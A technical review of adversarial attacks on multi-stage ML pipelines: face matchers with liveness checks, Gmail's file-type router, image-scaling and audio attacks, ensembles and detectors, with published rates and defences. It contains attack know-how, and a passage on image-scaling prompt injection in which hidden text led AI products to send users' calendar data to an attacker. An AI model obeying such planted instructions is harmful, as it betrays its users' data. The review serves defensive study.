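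Methods that fooled the matchers more often tended to pass the liveness check less often. The simplest of the eight methods fooled the three matchers 21–25% of the time and passed one liveness model 5.3% of the time. The most successful method against the matchers fooled them 33–44% of the time but passed the same liveness model 2.3% of the time. One method that was rather weak against the matchers was an exception, with a pass rate of 2.1%.

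Zhou and colleagues also added the parts of their attack one at a time, and the results show that getting better at fooling one model can do little to get a picture past both. Improving the technique for fooling matchers raised the success rate against one of them from 23.5% to 62.3%, but the share of pictures that also passed the unseen liveness model rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Adding a liveness loss raised that share to 14.7%, and balancing the two losses raised it to 29.1%. Results were similar for the other two matchers, where the last step raised the share from about 14% to 27%.

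To balance the losses, Zhou and colleagues adjusted the weights during the search based on its progress against each model. The doubling suggests that one task had dominated the other when the weights were fixed, as in the example with gradients of lengths 10 and 1.

The formula for two checks shows whether the same pictures tended to fool both models. Of the finished pictures, 61.3% fooled that first matcher and 41.0% passed the unseen liveness model. If these successes were independent, 25.1% would have passed both, but 29.1% did, which gives a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.17. The correlations for the other two matchers are 0.17 and 0.13. A picture that fooled the matcher was somewhat more likely than average to pass the liveness check too, perhaps because some of the starting fakes were better than others. The correlation is small, and most of the attacker's gain came from raising the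 two separate success rates.

The earlier methods give a similar result. The simplest one fooled the first matcher 23.5% of the time and the known liveness model 5.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts that it would fool both 1.2% of the time, close to the 1.1% that Zhou and colleagues measured. But a designer who expected the 5.3% rate to hold against later attackers would have been wrong, because the joint attack passed the same liveness model 94.4% of the time.

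Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on three matchers trained to resist adversarial examples. The joint attack fooled these matchers 63–74% of the time, more often than it fooled the ordinary versions, and its images passed both stages 49.3% of the time on average.

It is less clear how strongly the two models conflict. In the 2024 version, Zhou and colleagues argue that opposed gradients, not just unequal ones, limit joint attacks. Yet when they added a liveness loss to a basic attack on the matcher, the rate of passing the known liveness model rose from 5.3% to 95.9%, while success against the three matchers fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. This suggests that the two models conflict little at that level of success.

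They then added a term that makes the two models' gradients more alike near the image. Joint success rose from 44.9% to 56.2% with the known liveness model and from 22.6% to 37.2% with the unseen one, which fits their explanation. But the term also randomly transforms the image during the search, an established way to make adversarial examples transfer better, so some of the gain may have come from the transformations.

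The protection that an unseen liveness model provides also varies widely in the 2024 figures. On OULU-NPU, the joint success rate against it ranged from 14.7% to 37.2%, depending on which matcher the attacker used as a substitute. On an older dataset, CASIA-MFSD, it reached 60.8%. These rates are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because the simplest attack's success rates against the individual models are the same in both versions, but its joint rates differ. Still, a company can't assume that keeping its liveness model secret will always stop half of the attacks.

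### One picture for several people or systems

An attacker can add other conditions to the same sum. One picture might have to match two people, so that both can use one passport, or match one victim in two different systems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, treat all such cases as one problem and minimise

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert f_m(x_{adv})-f_m(x_n)\rVert}{\tau_m},$$

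where $f_m$ is the matcher of system $m$, $\tau_m$ is its threshold, and $x_n$ is a picture of person $n$. Dividing by the threshold puts the systems on one scale. A distance of 0.25 is close to the limit in a system with a threshold of 0.30, but leaves plenty of room in one with a threshold of 0.43.

In the main tests, the attacker had the matcher and a photograph of the victim, but not the one the victim had enrolled. Across three matchers, pictures aimed at one person succeeded 93–99% of the time, and pictures aimed at two people matched each of them 89–92% of the time. When the attacker had the enrolled photographs, both kinds of attack always worked.

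The difference arises because a picture aimed at one person can have almost the same embedding as the attacker's photograph of that person, while a picture aimed at two people has to have an embedding between theirs. For FaceNet, the average distance from the attacker's photographs was 0.003 with one person and 0.14 with two, and the threshold was 0.30. A distance of 0.14 is within the threshold, but it leaves less room for the difference between the attacker's photograph of a victim and the enrolled one.

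It is easier to make one picture fool two systems than to make it match two people, because each system has its own embeddings and the picture can be close to the victim in both. FaceNet accepted 98.7% of the pictures built for it alone, about 92% of those that also had to fool a second matcher, and 88.5% of those aimed at two people. These rates are for one matcher at a time, so the share that passes both can be lower. If two systems each accept 92% of the pictures but reject different ones, only 84% would pass both.

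Wang and colleagues also made an "average face" from pictures of 50 people and tried it on people outside that group. It matched between 0% and 39% of the users, depending on the matcher and the dataset. They set the thresholds so that false matches and false non-matches were equally common, which admitted between 1.2% and 6.2% of ordinary impostors. A login that met the NIST requirement of a false match rate of one in 10,000 would be harder to fool with any of these pictures.

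Their most useful test for pipeline design treated a defence as another system to satisfy. They used two filters that clean a picture before it reaches the matcher. Without the filters, the attack always succeeded. With them, an attack that ignored the filters succeeded 19.7% of the time against one and 5.0% against the other. When they included the filter in the attack's objective, success rose to 95.0% and 98.4%. The attacker had full knowledge of the filters, which is equivalent to having a copy of the liveness model, and the result was much the same.

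The filters also increased errors for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues report an error rate at the balanced threshold of 0.35% with no filter, and 10.31% and 5.00% with the two filters. Customers would have faced these extra errors while getting little protection against an attacker who knew about the filters.

### From altered files to a real camera

Singh et al., Zhou et al. and Wang et al. altered image files and gave them directly to the models, so their results apply most closely to an injection attack, in which the attacker replaces the camera's output. An attacker standing in front of a real camera cannot set each pixel, because lighting, distance, head angle and the camera's processing all alter the picture before any model receives it. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) adds that such an attacker also seldom has access to the target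 model.

*Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector* (2025) reports that similarity scores fell by only 14% on average between the digital attack and the physical one. The effect on the success rate depends on how far the scores were above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.70 drops to 0.60 and still passes, while a score of 0.55 drops to 0.47 and fails. In a pipeline, the attacker needs some margin at every stage, and enlarging the change to gain margin at the matcher may use up the margin at the detector or the liveness check.

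A similar conflict arises with physical attacks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *ProjAttacker* that earlier ones often failed liveness detection, and that masks fail partly because they cover the face. Their attack uses projected light, which leaves the face uncovered, and models how skin reflects the light and how the camera processes it.

Physical attacks on both stages are possible, however. The review *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes 3D-printed textures worn on the face that can evade both recognition and anti-spoofing, but finds that adversarial makeup has been hard to carry over to real conditions. In experiments, printed photographs under deliberately altered lighting have fooled a liveness model and other parts of a face recognition pipeline. Changing the lighting alters the input to every stage at once and doesn't require control over individual pixels.

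Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested the trade-off between matching the target and looking live. They used a reflection to lay one person's face over another's before the light reached the camera. A brighter reflection should bring the image closer to the target, but it also adds optical traces, so the attacker looks for an intermediate brightness. As the reflection went from nothing to full strength, the share of frames accepted fell from 90% to 80% for one liveness model and from 95% to 89% for another. A third accepted about 94% in both cases.

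They describe the attack as beating several components at once and report acceptance rates of up to 32.75% at the matcher. Most of the acceptances behind that figure were matches with a third person, neither the subject nor the target, which doesn't help someone trying to log in as a chosen victim. No matcher accepted more than 9.3% of frames as the intended target, even with a threshold that admitted 5% of ordinary impostors, which is 500 times the NIST limit.

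Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested the stages separately, so they give no joint success rate, but the share of frames that pass every stage and are accepted as the target can't exceed 9.3%. The matcher that reached 9.3% accepted at least one frame as the target in 27 of the 100 videos. A system that needs only one matching frame would therefore be much more vulnerable than the rate per frame suggests.

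The liveness results are harder to interpret because Fitzsimmons and Czajka photographed faces on a laptop screen instead of living people. A working liveness check should have rejected almost all of those frames even without a reflection, but the three models accepted 90–95% of them. Fitzsimmons and Czajka expect that living subjects would not change their main conclusions. That may be right for the matchers, but the liveness models were already failing to recognise a screen, so their results are weak evidence of how a working check would respond to a reflection over a real face.

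## Errors handed from one model to the next

In the face experiments, one picture had to pass every model's check. Some pipelines can fail even when their final model makes no mistake, because an early stage determines what the later ones receive, or whether they run at all.

### Faults between the models

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues report what they learned from attacking a machine learning product with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to the product's code and models. They do not name the product or count its flaws, so their evidence is qualitative.

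Researchers found that weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the models' outputs. More accurate models do not fix these faults. In a login that averages its scores, for example, a better matcher can make it easier for a photograph of the victim to pass.

Models in the product also acted on the outputs of other models. When an early model failed to stop an invalid input, the later ones processed data outside their valid range. A face matcher has the same problem because it returns a list of numbers for any picture, even one of a wall, and the login rule compares those numbers with the enrolled face as usual. According to Evtimov and colleagues, an attacker who controls such an input can compromise the whole system. A merely unusual input can make the later stages behave unpredictably, which reveals information about the system.

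The obvious remedy is to reject invalid inputs at the start, but the team found that the checks meant to do so were weaker and more improvised than the models they protected. One reason is a lack of training data. Large public datasets for object detection do not label printed or projected objects separately from real ones, so detectors learn to find both. A neural network used as a validity check may also be open to adversarial examples. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues left open whether one input could fool both the check and the model behind it, and the later experiments on liveness checks and face matchers showed that it can.

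Pipelines also slow down repairs. Later code often depends on a particular pattern in a model's outputs, and a system that has stored old outputs must keep the old model running until the new one has processed enough data. A face login has this problem if a new matcher's embeddings are not comparable with the enrolled ones. Evtimov and colleagues saw exploitable flaws persist for long periods as a result. They recommend leaving the main model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can replace quickly. They also suggest adding models that check one another, and locking out users after repeated failures.

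### Gmail's malware filter

Gmail's filter saves computing time by routing each attachment that passes the quick signature check to a scanner for its file type. Such a scanner can be faster and more accurate than a general one, but the filter first has to identify each file's type.

Older routers look for known patterns in a file's first few bytes. This works for ordinary files because most formats are easy to identify when undisguised. Google added Magika, a neural network that takes 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and gives a probability for each possible type. By Google's figures, which Nasr and colleagues quote, Magika improved file identification by 12% on a standard accuracy score. The filter could then send 11% more files to specialised document scanners, and the share of unidentified files fell to 3%.

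Magika therefore improved the scanning of ordinary files. Its designers had said openly that they had not built it to resist adversarial examples, but Gmail came to rely on it for some file types because it was more accurate than the older routers.

A router can matter more than the scanner behind it. Let $m$ be the share of malware that the router sends to the wrong scanner, $d_r$ the share that the right scanner detects, and $d_w$ the share that the wrong one detects. The share of malware that gets through these two phases is

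$$(1-m)(1-d_r)+m(1-d_w).$$

Suppose the right scanner detects 99% of malware and the wrong one detects 10%. If the router sends 3% of files to the wrong scanner, 3.7% of the malware gets through. If an attacker raises the router's error rate to 90%, that share rises to 81.1%. Replacing the right scanner with a perfect one would lower it only to 81.0%, because most of the files never reach that scanner.

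Misrouting a file is also easier for an attacker than getting it past the specialised scanner. To evade that scanner, a malware author has to hide what the program does, which takes skill and a lot of work. The router is an ordinary neural network that identifies only the file type, and researchers already had standard methods for fooling such networks. The public copy of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could study the router with full access.

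Nasr and colleagues first tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that it recognised. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify the file type about 90% of the time, but they did not require the altered files to still work. They then added that requirement and tested seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents. Changing 13 bytes caused an error in 90% of cases. That is less than 1% of the data Magika processes, and usually a far smaller share of the whole file.

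The 90% is the router's failure rate, not the chance of getting malware through Gmail. The evidence for the whole filter is a single proof of concept, which shows that misrouting can defeat the filter but not how often it would. With the Gmail team's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent one altered malicious PDF, and Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect, and had to prepare it so that Gmail's other checks did not stop it or send it to the right scanner. That preparation could keep some recipients' computers from opening the file normally.

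### Repairing the router

Google could stop using the public copy of Magika and train a private one. Nasr and colleagues tested this defense by retraining the same design from a different random starting point. An attacker who trained one substitute model and changed 10 bytes still fooled the private model 35% of the time.

Retraining protected too little because two networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. A malware sender can also change more bytes or try again with another file. When the attacker used several substitute models together, the success rate rose almost to that of a direct attack.

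Nasr and colleagues tested three other defences, which had the same weakness. They varied the private model's internal design, changed which parts of the file it used, and trained the public and private models to respond differently to small changes. Each defence reduced transfer from a single substitute model, but attackers with more substitutes recovered much of the loss. When the private model used different parts of the file, for example, an attacker with enough substitutes could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

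The researchers also tried adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. This helped against changes of the size used in training, but larger changes soon succeeded almost every time. Magika's accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15. At Gmail's scale, even the smaller drop would affect many files.

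The successful defence scrambled the router's input with a secret key. The private system divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. The private model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who changes a byte doesn't know how the model's input will change, because that depends on the key. A substitute model trained with another key learns different patterns, so examples that fool it are much less likely to fool the private model.

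One round of encryption is a compromise, because full encryption would make the bytes look random and leave the model almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy fell sharply as Nasr and colleagues added rounds. With one round, it fell only slightly, and the extra delay was less than a microsecond per file.

In the next test, the attacker had 512 substitute models, each with a different key. Even after changing 50 bytes, the attacker fooled the defended router only 20% of the time. This is a large improvement, but comparing it with the earlier 90% success rate with 13 bytes changed exaggerates the effect of the scrambling, because that attacker had the exact model and this one did not. The 35% success rate against a retrained model is a better baseline, and it came from an attacker with only one substitute.

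The defence depends on keeping the key and the model secret. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with full access, or by sending many test files to the real system. Large numbers of random changes can also mislead the router. They aimed to make the router no longer the weakest part of the filter, and Google has added the defence to Gmail.

A filter could also send doubtful files to several scanners, so that one routing mistake would not decide the outcome. But each extra scan uses some of the computing time that routing was meant to save.

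### Cropping and resizing

Even a stage without a neural network can alter evidence. For instance, software that crops a selfie tightly before the liveness check may remove the edge of the phone on which an attacker is showing the victim's photograph. The tests with different face detectors showed that a change in cropping can also spoil an attack on the matcher.

Resizing can change a picture much more. Most image models need an input of a fixed size, often a few hundred pixels on each side, so software shrinks larger pictures first. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explain why this can be a weakness. Many resizing methods calculate each pixel of the small picture from a few pixels in the large one and ignore the rest. If the method shrinks each side by a factor $\beta$ and uses a window $\sigma$ pixels wide, the share of the original pixels that affects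 the result is at most

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

When a scaling method with a one-pixel-wide window shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it uses only one pixel in 16. An attacker can change those pixels to control the small picture, while the other 15 in each group keep the large one looking normal. The model then receives a different picture from the one a person sees. It may classify that picture correctly and still give the wrong answer about the original, so making the model more robust does not help. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) points out that the scaling algorithm and the model are both possible targets.

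*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) first demonstrated the attack, which worked on image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun even though the services did not disclose how they resized images.

Quiring and colleagues tested image-scaling attacks on 600 pictures with three widely used software libraries. The shrunken picture always got the classification the attacker wanted, except with one scaling method in the Pillow library, where the attack succeeded 87% of the time. In a study with 36 participants, most attacks on the other two libraries went unnoticed once the original was more than five times the size of the model's input on each side. Participants always spotted the hidden picture with two of Pillow's methods, because those methods use a wider window of the original's pixels the more the picture shrinks.

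One fix averages all the pixels in each area, so that none is ignored. Quiring and colleagues designed new attacks against this method that still produced the small picture they wanted, but only by overwriting so much of the large one that the change was obvious every time. A second fix rebuilds the important pixels from their neighbours before resizing. It restored the original classification in at least 99.6% of attacks and also worked against attackers who knew about it.

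Both fixes take extra time, and averaging can blur detail that a model needs. Still, Quiring and colleagues call the result a "rare success" for defence in this field. They attribute it to resizing being a short, fixed calculation that, unlike a neural network, they could analyse completely. Some of the same researchers later developed ways to detect these attacks, so that organisations can search image collections for them (*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, 2023).

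The fixes help less with a selfie login. They make the large and small pictures agree, which matters if a person reviews the original or two stages use different sizes. But they don't stop an attacker from submitting a picture that openly shows the victim. The attack also requires control over individual pixels, so it is a threat mainly when the attacker can upload a file or replace the camera's output.

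When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the defence developed by its researchers Quiring and colleagues, it said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated image-scaling attacks on commercial AI products, including several of Google's, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). The user saw a harmless picture, but after resizing it contained written instructions to the AI model. In one demonstration, the system sent the user's calendar data to the attacker.

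Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product must resize images, it should show the user exactly what the model receives. The company considers it more important to require the user's explicit approval before text in an image can start a sensitive action. This protects the user even if hidden text reaches the model another way.

Resizing remains a problem for models that read both pictures and text. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) describes images containing hidden text that models could read only after the images were heavily shrunk. General-purpose changes to the input gave little protection. A detector that checks whether an image keeps the same meaning at different sizes reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, without rejecting any of the harmless images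 in the test. When the attacker made one attempt to account for the detector, it reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. Models that read the hidden text usually did not obey it. In tests with web-browsing AI agents, the attack changed what the agent did only about 4% of the time.

### When the whole chain is harder to fool

An attacker who fools Gmail's router avoids a later obstacle, but intermediate stages can also add obstacles. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, studied systems that identify people by voice. A microphone turns sound into numbers, which software in many systems then converts into a spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength over time. A neural network uses the spectrogram to identify the speaker.

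Most earlier researchers had tested the network alone, or counted an attack as hidden if people could not hear it. Travers and colleagues argue that this made systems look less secure than they are, because a defender can also examine the signal between stages. In one system, any spectrogram that came from real sound had a mathematical symmetry. Attacks that altered the spectrogram directly broke the symmetry, and one line of code detected them all. An attacker who knows about the check can preserve the symmetry, but that takes a larger change and more computation.

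They also tested an attack that hides its changes in high frequencies, which people hear poorly. Telephone equipment normally removes many of these frequencies. On 150 recordings, the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 31.3%. Filtering out the highest frequencies before the recordings reached the network raised accuracy to 79.3%, and a slightly stricter filter raised it to 92%. The attack was not designed to get past the filter, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

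With full access to the system, Travers and colleagues could fool the network and leave less evidence in the spectrogram by using a joint objective, similar to the attacks on a face matcher and a liveness check. When accuracy was down to 40%, the spectrogram had changed half as much as in an ordinary attack, but the sound had changed about 1.25 times as much. People with brief training rated these recordings normal almost as often as clean, genuine ones.

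The attack was much harder to hide without access to the target system. Using a substitute system, Travers and colleagues could still reduce the target's accuracy from 93% to zero, but they had to make changes to the sound 10 to 100 times larger than with full access. The changes were even larger when they also tried to hide them in the spectrogram. The two systems gave similar final answers but had different intermediate signals, so an attack that looked normal inside the substitute did not look normal inside the target.

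These attacks only had to make the network name the wrong speaker, but someone impersonating a bank customer must be accepted as that particular customer, which is usually harder to achieve with a substitute model. The results therefore support using intermediate checks against attackers without inside knowledge, but give much less reason to rely on them against someone who has a copy of the system.

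A check on the spectrogram gives the attacker another condition to meet, whereas a mistake by Gmail's router can exclude the best scanner from the decision.

### Inputs that create too much work

An early stage also determines how much work the later ones must do. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that exploit this to make a pipeline slow or expensive to run. These attacks threaten the system's availability and don't aim to get a false face or a malicious file accepted.

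The computation that a pipeline needs for an input $x$ is roughly

$$C(x)=\sum_v c_v\,n_v(x),$$

where $c_v$ is the cost of running model $v$ once and $n_v(x)$ is the number of times that the input causes it to run. In a traffic camera system, for example, an object detector may send each person it finds to a face recogniser and each car to a number plate reader. False detections therefore create extra work for the later models.

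In one such pipeline, an ordinary image produced an average of 1.7 detections of people and 0.25 of cars. Li and colleagues altered images so that the detector found about 980 cars in each, which increased computation 983-fold. Images altered to produce detections of people yielded about 1,080 each but increased computation only 336-fold, because each face took about a third as much work as each number plate. Delay, however, increased more with people (305-fold) than with cars (87-fold), because the system handled the many small face recognition jobs mostly one after another. Which attack does more damage therefore depends on whether the operator is short of computing power or time.

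Across five pipelines, Li and colleagues increased computation by up to 2,407 times. Earlier attacks, which targeted the detector without considering where its detections went next, increased it by at most 117 times. When Li and colleagues had only a substitute for the detector, the increase was up to 58 times. The pipelines used untrained or partly trained models, so the results show how computation can multiply in such a design but are weaker evidence about a working product.

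Li and colleagues therefore also built a more realistic traffic system from fully trained models. When every image was altered as an attack, the system's speed fell from 0.578 images a second to 0.006, and ten images caused 9,315 number plate readings instead of 6. Even with one altered image in 100, the system ran at about half its normal speed.

Limiting the length of the queues between models restored 50–69% of the normal speed, but it did so by discarding about 96% of the detections. Li and colleagues warn that a traffic camera in this state would miss 96% of passing vehicles while appearing to work normally. Their test doesn't establish that figure, because nearly all the discarded detections were false ones that the attack had created. The risk of missing real vehicles is still serious, since a full queue discards real and false detections alike.

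They propose giving each path a budget based on its normal share of the work, so that a sudden increase triggers an alert instead of slowing the whole system. They also suggest monitoring how often inputs take each path, which could reveal an attack spread over many images. They did not test either idea.

A security system with such a budget would also need a rule for items that exceed it. If an overloaded email filter holds attachments until it can scan them, the attack causes delays. If it delivers them unscanned, an attacker could overload the filter to get malware through.

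## Ensembles of similar models and added detectors

A filter that sends each file to a single scanner depends on choosing the right one. A designer can instead give several models the same job and combine their answers, which is called an ensemble, or add a detector that rejects inputs that appear to have been tampered with. Both defenses can work well against attackers who don't know about them, but attackers who do have usually got through, often with changes too small for a person to notice.

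### Why an input made for one model fools another

Two networks trained on entirely different pictures can still share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained a network on each half. An attacker with full access to one network and none to the other fooled the second network 98% of the time.

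Transfer required larger changes. Carlini and Wagner measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distortion with transfer was 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who had the target network itself.

Networks that learn the same task from similar data come to depend on many of the same features, so their gradients partly agree. A simple calculation shows why an attacker gains from using several substitutes. Suppose that each network's gradient has length 1 and is made up of a part common to all the networks and a part peculiar to that one. Let $s$ be the squared length of the common part, and let all the other parts be at right angles to it and to one another. If the attacker averages the gradients of $K$ substitutes, the common part survives in full while the peculiar parts shrink. The cosine of the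 angle between that average and an unseen network's gradient is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+(1-s)/K}} .$$

A cosine of 1 would mean that the attacker's small steps work as well as they would with the target's own gradient. If $s=0.2$, one substitute gives a cosine of 0.20 and ten give 0.38, but adding more can never raise it above 0.45. This is a rough guide because real gradients change as the picture changes, but it fits the tests on Gmail's router, where attackers with several substitutes did much better than attackers with one.

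Carlini and Wagner saw the same effect when they attacked a defence based on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units each time it runs. The defence rejects a picture if the network's outputs vary too much between runs. The attacker can't know which units will be off, so Carlini and Wagner looked for pictures that each fooled many versions of the network with different random units switched off. These pictures beat the defence 98% of the time. They also beat the same defence on a separately trained network, to which the attacker had no access, 90% of the time.

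### When a vote helps

Several works argue for voting. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if the members of an ensemble fail independently, the failure rate of a majority vote falls exponentially as the ensemble grows.

The result helps the defender only if the attack fools each member less than half the time. If the attack fools each member 30% of the time, a vote among three independent members fails 21.6% of the time, and a vote among 21 fails 2.6% of the time. If it fools each member 60% of the time, the larger ensemble is weaker, failing 82.6% of the time compared with 64.8% for the ensemble of three.

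The same work gives similar bounds for weakly correlated members. An attacker who optimises against the whole ensemble raises both the failure rate of each member and the correlation between them, so rates measured on older attacks may not predict the rates on new ones. For example, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble that chose among its members at random. Because the members had the same architecture, a standard attack found adversarial examples that worked on all of them.

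### The early re-tests

Most early defences looked strong because their designers had tested them on attacks made for undefended models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence is completely specified, with knowledge of how the defence works.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of defences to see whether several weak ones could together make a strong one. The first, called feature squeezing, runs the same classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling clean pictures from adversarial ones. The second adds 20 specialist networks to a general digit classifier. Each specialist classifies only some of the digits,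 and the designers expected an adversarial example to make the networks give different answers. The third combines three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejects a picture if any of them flags it.

The table gives the average distortion that He and colleagues needed. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs.

| Defence | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
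|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every picture. For CIFAR-10, the combined squeezing defence apparently took less distortion to beat than one of its parts. This is probably because the search missed smaller distortions that would have beaten that part, since a picture that gets past the whole defence should nearly always fool that part too. The figures are therefore better read as upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs.

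He and colleagues also tested whether examples made to fool one of the three detectors would fool the other two. One detector examines the picture, and another examines the classifier's intermediate layers. Examples made for either one fooled the other 43–51% of the time. They fooled the third detector, which estimates how typical the classifier's last hidden layer looks, 92–96% of the time. The higher rate is weak evidence that the detectors share weaknesses, because the third detector hardly worked on these photographs. Carlini and Wagner found that it rated altered CIFAR-10 pictures as more typical than the originals 80% of the time.

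Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, and an attacker with full knowledge beat every one. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple pictures. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. The intermediate-layer detector, for instance, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of clean pictures.

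Another design used a series of detectors, any of which could reject a picture, but it rejected too many clean pictures to be useful. Against the stronger attack, the first detector caught 62% of altered digits and rejected 37% of clean ones. The whole series rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

A detector can also work for a reason unrelated to attacks. One of the ten succeeded on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of its pictures are almost always black, and ordinary attacks happened to brighten them. It did not distinguish clean from altered photographs in CIFAR-10. Dropout was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It made attackers change CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much, though people still couldn't see the changes.

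By 2020 most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still beat all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences. Three of the 13 defences were ensembles, and the table shows the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that each ensemble still classified correctly under attack.

| How the members differ | Designers' test | Re-test |
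|---|---|---|
| Each answers a different yes-or-no question about the picture | 57% | Under 5% |
| They disagree about which wrong answers are most plausible | 48% | 0% |
| They calculate with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the designers allowed changes about three times as large as those in the re-test, so the actual gap is wider than the figures show.

The designers' attack on the ensemble of yes-or-no questions had failed because the code that combined the answers was numerically unstable, which spoiled the gradients the attack depended on. This is an example of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't lead to them. For the ensemble trained to disagree, the designers had stopped the search too early. Running it for longer and repeating it cut accuracy from 48% to 7%, and a different kind of search found the remaining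 adversarial examples. That ensemble's training also encouraged diversity only among the wrong answers, which doesn't require the members to have different weaknesses.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples has only a limited advantage over classifying them correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the original picture showed. Suppose a system labels an unaltered picture correctly and, for every change up to size $\epsilon$, either rejects the result or still labels it correctly. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$.

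The new classifier runs the system on the picture it receives and uses the label if the system gives one. If the system rejects the picture, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for a picture that the system accepts, and uses that label. The search must find something, because the unaltered original is within range. Anything it finds is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

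from the original, and the system labels every picture it accepts within that distance correctly. If the system has this property for 75% of pictures, the classifier is right on at least 75% of them.

The search would take far too much computation to run in practice, but the theorem helps judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. One detector's published results implied a classifier that got 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under changes of a certain size, when the best known classifier got 30% right. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers better than any then known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and most had tested only fixed attacks.

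This doesn't prove the 12 claims were false. Unlimited computation might make robust classification much easier, although Tramèr argues that a shortage of training data is the more likely obstacle. The proof also needs a measure of distance for which two changes of size $\epsilon/2$ can't add up to more than $\epsilon$. The usual way of measuring a patch stuck on a picture lacks that property, so the theorem doesn't directly cover patterned glasses. It also doesn't cover a liveness check's main task, recognising paper and screens.

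Detection can still have a real advantage, since a detector can cover changes twice as large as a classifier can. Systems with mathematical guarantees differ by about that much. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 when each colour value may change by up to 4 steps out of 255. A system that could also reject pictures had a guarantee of 37% at 8 steps.

### Training members to have different weaknesses

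If attacks transfer between models because their gradients are similar, designers can train the members of an ensemble to have different gradients. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the hypothesis behind an early method of this kind, which is that members share more adversarial examples when their gradients point in the same direction.

*DVERGE* (2020) trains each member on the others' weaknesses. The method takes a picture with the correct label $y$ and alters it slightly, so that member $j$ responds inside as if it were a different picture. Every other member then learns to give the altered picture, $\tilde x_j$, its correct label. In simplified form, member $f_i$ minimises the objective that *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) sets out:

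$$\sum_{j\neq i}\ell\big(f_i(\tilde x_j),\,y\big).$$

*TRS* (2021) works on the gradients directly. It adds a term for every pair of members to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\ell\big(F_i(x),y\big)+\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathcal L_{TRS}(F_i,F_j,x,\delta).$$

The extra term encourages the two members to have different gradients and to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the picture changes. Smoothness matters because an attacker moves some distance from the original picture, and without smoothness, gradients that differ at the original might agree a short distance away.

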